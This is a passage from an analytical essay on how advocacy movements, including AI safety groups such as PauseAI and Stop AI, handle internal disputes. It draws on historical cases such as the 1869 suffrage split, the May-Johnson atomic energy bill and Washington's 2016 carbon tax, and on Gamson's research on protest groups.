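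With two separate samples of that size, a three-point rise would fall within the margin of error of nearly four points. Surveying the same people twice allows researchers to detect smaller changes. The lack of a comparison group that missed the protests is a bigger problem. The COP27 climate summit opened in the same week, and following environmental news closely might have led someone both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth.

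Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, one of the researchers, gave Transformer another example. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but her organisation credits it with drawing much more attention to home insulation. More moderate groups then made progress on policy. She also warned that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished".

The 2022 finding about agendas is probably the most relevant to AI groups. A commenter defended Leahy and Gabe by arguing that their open call for a halt provided a radical flank. If the experiments carry over, a more extreme demand alone won't make other people's demands look moderate. Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look moderate, but Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would not.

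Even that depends on the public telling the groups apart, which Leicht doubts would happen. Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two distinct groups, but PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and a shared history, and few people have heard of either. Some people would also see PauseAI as the radical flank, and the Center for AI Safety or the employees who signed the 2026 letter as the moderates.

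None of this justifies violence. The experiments couldn't measure injuries, prison sentences or new restrictions on protest, and support for a moderate group may not lead to a safety law. Nobody has yet run either kind of study on AI.

### Living with the disagreement

PauseAI handles splits in the movement by dividing the work among groups. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* uses four roles described by the activist Bill Moyer. Citizens make concern about a problem respectable, reformers work inside institutions, rebels force the issue onto the agenda, and change agents organise the public. PauseAI sees itself as a change agent and leaves policy drafting mostly to groups such as MIRI. It holds protests, including one with 300 people in London, to show politicians how many supporters it has, not to defy anyone.

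Separate organisations let people who disagree about tactics stop arguing and get on with their work, but none of them controls the others. Although PauseAI believes a movement needs rebels, it refuses to ally with groups it expects to foster violence or undermine its aims, so it depends on people it can't restrain. Separation can also confuse donors. PauseAI explained in one sentence of its funding appeal that PauseAI US was a separate entity with its own leadership and approach, and some readers objected that they couldn't judge one without a fuller account of the other.

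A code of conduct gives a group grounds for removing someone before they do harm. PauseAI has protesters pledge to stay peaceful, obey the law and put "action over doom". But someone expelled from a strict group may start a looser one, as Kirchner and Reichstadter did, and the strict group has no say over what they do there. The pledge also forbids statements that may damage the movement's reputation. A cautious volunteer could think this includes honest criticism, although PauseAI elsewhere asks its members to stay open to being wrong.

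Limits on public attacks can keep a dispute from becoming a feud. PauseAI tells members to criticise ideas, not people, and to assume good faith. Raemon proposed something similar for LessWrong, the forum where the argument over Tegmark's camps took place. Under that proposal, people should feel free to point out important disagreements, but anyone who deliberately encourages factions should admit it and explain why the damage is worth it. However, such rules favour whoever is already in charge. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained to Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys". A norm of assuming good faith makes that view harder to challenge.

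Open dissent avoids this problem. When Barak publicly rejected the 2025 statement but encouraged willing colleagues to sign it, readers learned his view and didn't have to guess whether OpenAI's staff were free to differ. A discussion forum can tolerate any amount of open dissent, but a campaign has to limit it, because a politician who hears five demands from one group can safely ignore them all.

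PauseAI expects its members to want a pause, but they can want it for different reasons, such as worries about extinction, cyberattacks or democracy. Its leaders describe the pause as a tool and say they would back a better one if it came along. Leicht would expect many of their volunteers to call such a switch a betrayal.

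## How earlier movements handled disagreement over a law, a strategy or a leader

Older movements also argued over laws, strategies and leaders, and enough time has passed to see the results. American suffragists, atomic scientists, environmentalists and peace activists each had a dispute in which both sides wanted roughly the same thing.

### Suffragists and the Fifteenth Amendment

In 1866 Elizabeth Cady Stanton, Susan B. Anthony, Lucy Stone, Frederick Douglass and others founded the American Equal Rights Association to win the vote for women and for Black Americans. In 1869 its members were arguing about the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress had sent to the states that February. The amendment would stop states from denying citizens the vote because of race, but would still let them deny it because of sex.

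Some members had already lost trust in one another. In 1867 Kansas held referendums on Black suffrage and women's suffrage, and voters rejected both. Around that time Stanton and Anthony took money from George Francis Train, a wealthy Democrat and notorious racist, which alienated the association's abolitionists, according to the notes to Oberlin College's *Lucy Stone to Antoinette Brown Blackwell*. Abolitionists then accused Stanton and Anthony's circle of being Democrats themselves. In a reply that appears in Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, the suffragists called this revenge for making "a higher demand" than the abolitionists, which was votes for every citizen regardless of sex or race.

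The association met in New York in May 1869. Douglass supported the amendment because he thought Black men needed the vote more urgently than women did. Mobs in the South were killing Black people, and he called the ballot a question of life and death for them. When someone asked whether this was also true of Black women, he agreed, but said that mobs attacked them because they were Black, not because they were women.

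Stone, whose speech appears in Speaking While Female's *In Favor of the 15th Amendment*, said Stanton and Douglass were each "perhaps right" to put their own group first. She warned that the cause would be lost if its supporters argued for only one class of people. She wanted votes for women as much as Stanton did, but hoped every state would ratify the amendment anyway.

Stanton and Anthony opposed ratification of the 15th Amendment. They made a serious argument that it would give every man power over every woman and do nothing for Black women. Sojourner Truth, who had escaped from slavery, had raised the same problem in 1867. The National Park Service's *Why the Women's Rights Movement Split Over the 15th Amendment* quotes her complaint that people made a great stir about Black men's rights, "but not a word about the colored woman".

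Stanton and Anthony also used racist arguments. In a January 1869 speech, Stanton gave mocking names to imaginary Black, Irish, German and Chinese men, said they didn't know a monarchy from a republic, and asked her audience to picture them making laws for educated women such as Lucretia Mott. Anthony told the May meeting that if the country wouldn't give everyone the vote, the most intelligent should get it first. The historian Ellen DuBois, in *Reconstruction and the Battle for Women Suffrage*, writes that Stanton felt betrayed by longtime male allies, but also believed that "educated" women like herself deserved the vote more than men who had just left slavery.

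Douglass praised Stanton's record on equal rights before objecting to the mocking names. The meeting didn't adopt his resolutions, but according to the Frederick Douglass Papers Project, he got a more consistently warm reception than any other leading participant.

Two days after the meeting, Stanton and Anthony formed the National Woman Suffrage Association, which was led only by women. It wanted a constitutional amendment giving women the vote and also took up causes such as divorce law. That November Stone and Julia Ward Howe helped found the American Woman Suffrage Association, which backed the Fifteenth Amendment, let men hold office and worked mostly state by state.

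The law that had divided the suffragists was settled within a year, when the states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment in 1870, but the two organisations stayed apart until 1890. Stone proposed a reunion in 1887, according to *American Equal Rights Association*, and it took three years to arrange.

It is hard to say how much the split harmed the women's suffrage movement. For two decades the movement paid for two sets of conventions and lecturers, and when the associations merged, women had full voting rights only in Wyoming, which was still a territory. But the merger didn't bring quick success. Four western states had given women the vote by the end of 1896, and no other state did so until 1910. The rival strategies, a federal amendment and state-by-state campaigns, also turned out to be compatible. A senator introduced the National Association's amendment in 1878, and Congress passed almost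 the same wording in 1919, by which time women could vote in enough states to influence congressmen.

The alliance between women's rights and Black rights suffered more lasting damage. The National Association left racial issues out of its founding purpose, and after 1890 the merged organisation courted white Southerners. *How Early Suffragists Left Black Women Out of Their Fight* (Little, 2017) recounts that some leading activists put votes for white women ahead of votes for everyone. Suffragists could think the Fifteenth Amendment inadequate without doing any of this. Truth had complained about the neglect of Black women without insulting anyone's race, and Stanton was calling for a Sixteenth Amendment for women, which people could have supported along with the Fifteenth.

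### Atomic scientists and the May-Johnson bill

In the autumn of 1945 many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb wanted the government to control atomic energy, but they disagreed about the first bill to do so. The War Department had drafted the bill, and two members of Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced it in October. It would have created a powerful commission on which military officers could serve, and breaking its security rules could have meant ten years in prison.

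Some of the most famous scientists thought the bill acceptable, despite some misgivings. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* names Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer told a House committee that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of America's wartime research, had supervised the drafting, and that their support was a strong argument for the bill. Busy voters rely on endorsements in the same way, though Oppenheimer knew the endorsers and had seen their judgement tested.

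Many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories weren't persuaded. They had put up with military control of research during the war, but they expected to exchange their findings freely again in peacetime. They found the penalties for security violations especially objectionable. The House committee had allowed a single day of hearings and agreed to a second after scientists complained. Herbert Anderson, a Chicago physicist, wrote that October that the bill had shaken his confidence in Oppenheimer, Fermi and the other leaders who had asked their colleagues to trust them. He still called them worthy men and guessed somebody had duped them.

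Objecting scientists from several sites then founded a federation in November 1945, now the Federation of American Scientists. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes the local associations active alongside it. Another group responded to the bill with a "Preliminary Statement", which *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists* describes as a manifesto. These scientists had no experience of lobbying but enormous prestige. An article from the period, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, called scientists "awesome creatures indeed" for having built the bomb.

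Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre, and President Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute that put civilians in charge and, as the American Physical Society recounts, supported sharing scientific information. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, opposed the new bill. According to Atomic Archive, he thought it was weak on security and gave the military too small a role. He also wanted soldiers to keep custody of the weapons, and he wanted the commissioners to be part-time because he expected such posts to attract more eminent people.

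The Senate passed the McMahon bill on 1 June 1946, and Truman signed it in August. The scientists got civilian control but much less openness than they wanted. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February, Congress tightened the secrecy provisions. The final act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, which was harsher than anything the scientists had objected to in the autumn.

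The American Physical Society gives the scientists' campaign most of the credit for this, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* calls the federation "instrumental" in passing the act. Both organisations represent the people they are praising. Truman's own advisers also disliked the May-Johnson bill, because a president would have had little control over its commission, so it might have failed even without the scientists' opposition. The federation did not achieve its larger goal, international control of atomic energy, in those years.

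The dispute did little harm to the movement, partly because it ended quickly. Scientists who had accepted the first bill because they saw nothing better had no reason to resist the second, and nobody had to admit they had been wrong about the bomb.

### Washington State's carbon tax

In November 2016, voters in Washington State voted on Initiative 732, which would have created the country's first statewide carbon tax. The tax would have started at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide and then risen. The state would have returned the money through a lower sales tax, a tax break for manufacturers and payments to low-income working families. Carbon Washington, the new group that wrote the measure, hoped this revenue-neutral design would appeal to conservatives. The group collected about 360,000 signatures to put the measure on the ballot.

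The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, an existing coalition of unions, environmental groups and organisations of people of colour, wanted instead to spend the money from a carbon price on clean energy, public transport and the communities that pollution had hurt most. It kept its own proposal off the ballot because I-732 was already on it, according to Planetizen's *Why Don't Environmentalists Support Washington's Carbon Tax Measure?*. Audubon wrote that environmental groups had to choose between "their plan and their allies" and a tax that others had proposed.

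Washington State's Democratic Party opposed the carbon tax measure, while Audubon Washington, a bird conservation group, supported it. The Alliance itself took no formal position, and The Christian Science Monitor had to correct its article *One state tests liberals' ability to rally around a carbon tax* on this point.

The Sierra Club (2016) chose "Do Not Support" as its position on the initiative, over the other options of Support, Neutral and Oppose. It said that low-income people and communities of colour suffer most from pollution and should have been at the centre of the discussion. It also admitted that some of its members had "worked tirelessly" for the initiative.

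The labour movement went further and urged people to vote no on I-732. The Stand (2016), the news site of the Washington State Labor Council, called for a policy that capped emissions, gave some flexibility to energy-intensive industries facing foreign competition, and reinvested the revenue. Daily Kos' *What is going on* reports that Front and Centered, a coalition of groups led by people of colour, complained that I-732 "poses as tax reform" and was a step backwards for climate justice.

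A column in Salon (2016) replied that critics like the Sierra Club were "conflating two issues". A carbon tax discourages pollution by making fossil fuels more expensive, whether the state spends the revenue on buses or gives it back, so someone who wants more money for buses can still vote for the tax. This is a good answer to a critic who cares only about emissions, although buses would cut emissions further, but a weaker one to the unions, which also cared about who would pay for the transition and who would get the new jobs.

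By 13 November 2016, with some votes still uncounted, 1,571,080 people had voted against Washington state's carbon tax and 1,091,626 for it, or 59% to 41%. Only King County, which includes Seattle, had a majority in favour, according to Carbon Tax Center's *The 2016 Washington state carbon tax referendum*. Reversing the result would have required about 240,000 no voters, or 15% of them, to vote yes. A united environmental movement might have persuaded some of them. But the fossil fuel industry also opposed the tax, and the Sierra Club's support presumably would not have changed the votes of many opponents in rural counties.

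The Sierra Club chose its words carefully, but a caption in Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax* still described groups like it as "aligned with the fossil fuel industry".

In 2018 the critics got the kind of measure they had asked for, a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy. It also lost, with about 43% of the vote, after oil companies spent about $30 million against it. So anyone who rejected I-732 because they expected voters to prefer the alternative was wrong, at least about 2018. Washington's legislature passed a law putting a price on carbon in 2021, and it took effect in 2023. If the missing endorsements did decide the 2016 vote, they delayed carbon pricing in the state by more than five years.

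### Disarmament groups in Austin

Activists sometimes disagree about things other than pending laws. In the 1980s the sociologist Robert Benford spent four years studying the movement against nuclear weapons, mainly groups in Austin, Texas, whose work he both observed and joined. His article *You Could Be the 100th Monkey* (1993) is about how activists motivated people to join, and another article he published that year is about what they argued over.

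Some arguments among groups that wanted disarmament were about diagnosis, such as whether to concentrate on the weapons or on the underlying causes of the arms race. Others were about prescription, or what should be done. Benford also identified arguments over presentation, meaning how to describe the danger so that people would act. Two groups could agree that both superpowers should freeze their arsenals and still disagree about whether to frighten the public or give it hope.

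Benford concluded that the disputes were both "detrimental and facilitative", in the words of *Infighting and Insurrection* (Ghaziani and Kretschmer, 2019), a review of research on conflict within movements. Arguing used up some organisations' resources until they could no longer mobilise anyone, but it spurred others on. It caused splits but also made some groups more cohesive. One benefit was a division of labour in which different groups made the case in different terms. Anton Leicht wants something similar from AI safety organisations, though in Austin it came from quarrels rather than a plan.

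Kretschmer writes in *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* that groups at the radical and moderate ends of the movement had the worst conflicts, both internally and with others, and eventually fell apart.

Benford watched these disputes as they happened, so he didn't depend on what people remembered or chose to write down. But he studied small volunteer groups in one movement, mostly in one city, and his taking part could have affected both the arguments and how he interpreted them. His work shows that disputes can have all these effects, but it doesn't show how often each occurs.

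The national movement had similar trouble. Kretschmer describes the Mobilization for Survival, an umbrella group that older peace organisations set up in 1977 to draw on the energy of local activists. Many recruits cared more about nuclear power stations than about war. They became the majority, attracted most of the media coverage and pushed the coalition to oppose everything nuclear. Founders of broad coalitions tend to fear this kind of takeover by newcomers. In the freeze campaign of the 1980s, moderates lobbied politely for gradual cuts while radicals broke into secure sites and poured their own blood on weapons. The two wings fought for control of the movement, and progress stalled.

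### Gamson's 53 groups

Individual cases can't show whether divided movements fail more often than united ones. The best-known attempt to find out is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by the sociologist William Gamson. Gamson drew a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, including many trade unions. He recorded whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for its members, and whether those members got what the group had asked for.

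*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 26 of the 53 groups (49%) succeeded by the second measure. Successful groups were more likely to have a single demand, to be bureaucratic and centralised, and to have avoided factional splits. Gamson wrote that "the sorry reputation of factionalism is a deserved one."

Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out that his only measure of internal conflict was formal schism, in which part of the group broke away. The result therefore doesn't apply to groups whose members argued constantly but stayed together. Anthropic employees who publicly criticise their company, or PauseAI members who disagree about tactics, would count as divided by this measure only if some of them left to start a rival organisation.

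Splits may cause campaigns to fail, but this is harder to establish because failing campaigns may also split when their members blame each other or give up on the strategy. Suppose splits had no effect on success, but five of the 26 successful groups split, and 14 of the 27 unsuccessful ones split after it was clear that they had lost. Then only 26% of the groups that split would have succeeded (5 of 19), compared with 62% of the others (21 of 34). These split counts are invented to illustrate that a large gap could appear even if no split caused a failure.

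Failure and splits could also have a common cause. For example, a government that infiltrates and harasses a group makes it more likely to fail and more likely to split over how to respond. Kretschmer gives another reason for caution, from research on the British anti-nuclear movement. Its members had disagreed about policy and strategy from the beginning, but outsiders noticed mainly when the movement declined.

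#### The reanalyses

Gamson printed his data in the book, so other researchers could check his conclusions. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used statistical methods that consider several characteristics of a group at once. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, lists what they found to matter, in order of importance:

1. The group didn't aim to replace its opponent.
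2. It had many allies.
3. It hadn't split into factions.
4. Its goals were specific and limited.
5. It was willing to use sanctions such as strikes.

In this analysis, factionalism matters, but less than alliances or the kind of goal a group pursues. A group that breaks with a partner to preserve its own unity might therefore lose more than it gains.

In 1992 Frey and colleagues reran Gamson's analysis on three versions of the sample, including one with corrections proposed by a critic of Gamson. They also found that groups without factions were more likely to win new advantages. Fuller reports that they thought this was probably because factions compete for the same resources and spend more time fighting each other than fighting their opponents.

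The critic, Jack Goldstone, had reached the opposite conclusion in 1980. He found that a group's organisation and tactics made no difference to whether it succeeded. Success depended on the timing of national crises, such as wars and depressions, which gave many groups their opportunity at once. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, calls this the strongest threat to Gamson's results and describes the long argument that followed. If Goldstone is right, holding a movement together through quiet years does little except ensure that it still exists when a crisis comes.

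All of these researchers used roughly the same 53 groups. Agreement among three of them shows that the pattern holds across different methods, but not that it would appear in a new sample. Giugni also reports a criticism that the groups weren't independent of one another. If one union's victory helps the next union to win, the 53 groups provide less evidence than 53 independent cases would.

#### Organisations and movements

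Gamson studied individual organisations, and what is bad for an organisation may be good for its movement. Fuller lists factionalism as a cause of failure, but she also cites studies in which movements did better with several organisations with different ideologies and tactics. One organisation would have struggled to do what three did in the civil rights movement, where the NAACP won court cases, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference ran mass campaigns, and younger activists in the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee took the greatest risks.

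*Are You One of Those Women?* (2015) reports that conflict between groups helped the Texas women's movement between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. One group distanced itself from another to win over powerful politicians, and the movement got the equal rights amendment it wanted. This evidence concerns a political outcome, whereas experiments on radical flanks measure opinions, but it comes from only one state.

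Political scientists have had the same argument about national liberation movements. In *The Structure of Success*, Krause compared 17 campaigns by the Palestinian and Algerian national movements and found, contrary to the conventional view that rebels must unite, that the number of strong groups mattered more than whether they were allied. Campaigns did best when one group dominated. Where two or more were strong, they competed for leadership at the expense of the shared goal, even when they had formally united. These were armed movements trying to found states, so the finding may not carry over to lobbying, but it is a reason to doubt that a joint committee would stop rival organisations from competing.

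Experts who answered Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) rated infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. They presumably know Gamson's work, so their opinion isn't independent of it.

### When separation helped and when it did damage

The National Organization for Women (NOW), founded in 1966, split twice in its early years. Some conservative members from Ohio left when NOW decided to support abortion rights, and later formed the Women's Equity Action League. Members with ties to labour unions left when the organisation backed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have cancelled laws that protected women workers. Ghaziani and Kretschmer describe the league as a safe haven for women who were uncomfortable with issues like abortion. Those women could keep working for equality, and NOW no longer had to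 reopen the question of abortion at every conference.

| Condition | Where separation was useful | Where it did damage |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute for the disputed measure | Congress could take up McMahon's bill instead | Washington's voters could only accept or reject I-732 |
| What the critics attacked | Atomic scientists attacked military control and secrecy | Stanton attacked the men whom the amendment would enfranchise |
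| Members and money | The Women's Equity Action League kept women whom NOW was losing | Both wings of the freeze campaign fought to control one movement |
| What happened once the issue was settled | Scientists on both sides could support the new bill | The suffrage associations stayed apart for 20 more years |

The first condition seems the most important. Critics can defeat a bill with little harm to their cause if legislators are ready to consider another one, as they were in December 1945. A referendum doesn't give voters another bill to consider. The groups that rejected I-732 did nearly everything one could ask of principled critics. They had a detailed alternative and mostly criticised the measure rather than its supporters, but the state still went without a carbon price for years.

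Abusive arguments can do harm that outlasts the dispute. Stanton and Anthony lost on the Fifteenth Amendment within a year, but their statements about Black men remained in print and gave Black suffragists good reason to doubt that "votes for women" included them. Douglass showed that one could plainly reject an ally's argument and acknowledge her record in the same speech, though this didn't prevent the split.

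Kretschmer argues that a growing movement can withstand a split because it has enough recruits and donors to support a new group without depriving the old one. In a shrinking movement, the two organisations compete for a smaller pool. Rules for settling disagreements also help. Small groups whose members know each other can decide by consensus, but this tends to break down as strangers join, and decentralised groups have been especially prone to splitting. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed nuclear power, had no adequate way to settle its members' differences and disintegrated.

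These conditions come from comparing a handful of cases, and another reader could draw up a different list. The atomic scientists, for instance, were also famous, few in number and lucky in their timing, and any of these might explain their success better than the existence of McMahon's bill.

### What a fair sample would need

The 1869 suffrage split, the fight over the May-Johnson bill, I-732 and the Austin study are included here because they are well known, and none is typical. Historians remember the split because the people were famous and the quarrel was bitter. Scientific societies like to retell the atomic scientists' campaign as part of their own history. I-732 drew national attention because it was the first of its kind and it seemed odd for environmentalists to reject a carbon tax. The Austin groups are in the literature because a sociologist was there and studied them.

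This kind of selection probably makes disagreement look more dramatic than it usually is. Members of a movement who argue about a bill for an evening and then carry on together leave few records for historians. Kretschmer similarly argues that splits attract little attention if the original organisation survives and a great deal if it doesn't. All four cases are also American, and each movement was large or prestigious enough for somebody to keep its papers.

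A fairer study would start from a list compiled without regard to disputes, such as every bill on a certain subject that came before state legislatures over 20 years. For each bill, the researchers would identify every organisation that had already declared support for the goal and record whether each one backed the bill, opposed it or stayed silent. They would need to do this from documents of the time, before looking at the outcome, because people who know that a campaign failed tend to find a quarrel to blame for it.

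Researchers would also have to record arguments, public criticism and formal splits separately, with dates, to tell whether a split came before or after the failure. They would need at least two measures of success, one for the organisation and one for the goal, since the National Association lost in 1870 but its amendment won half a century later. Gamson's random sample met some of these requirements, but 53 groups are too few to separate the effect of a split from the effects of money, allies, repression and timing. Several hundred bills might be enough, if the researchers accounted for the fact that one campaign often fights for many of them.
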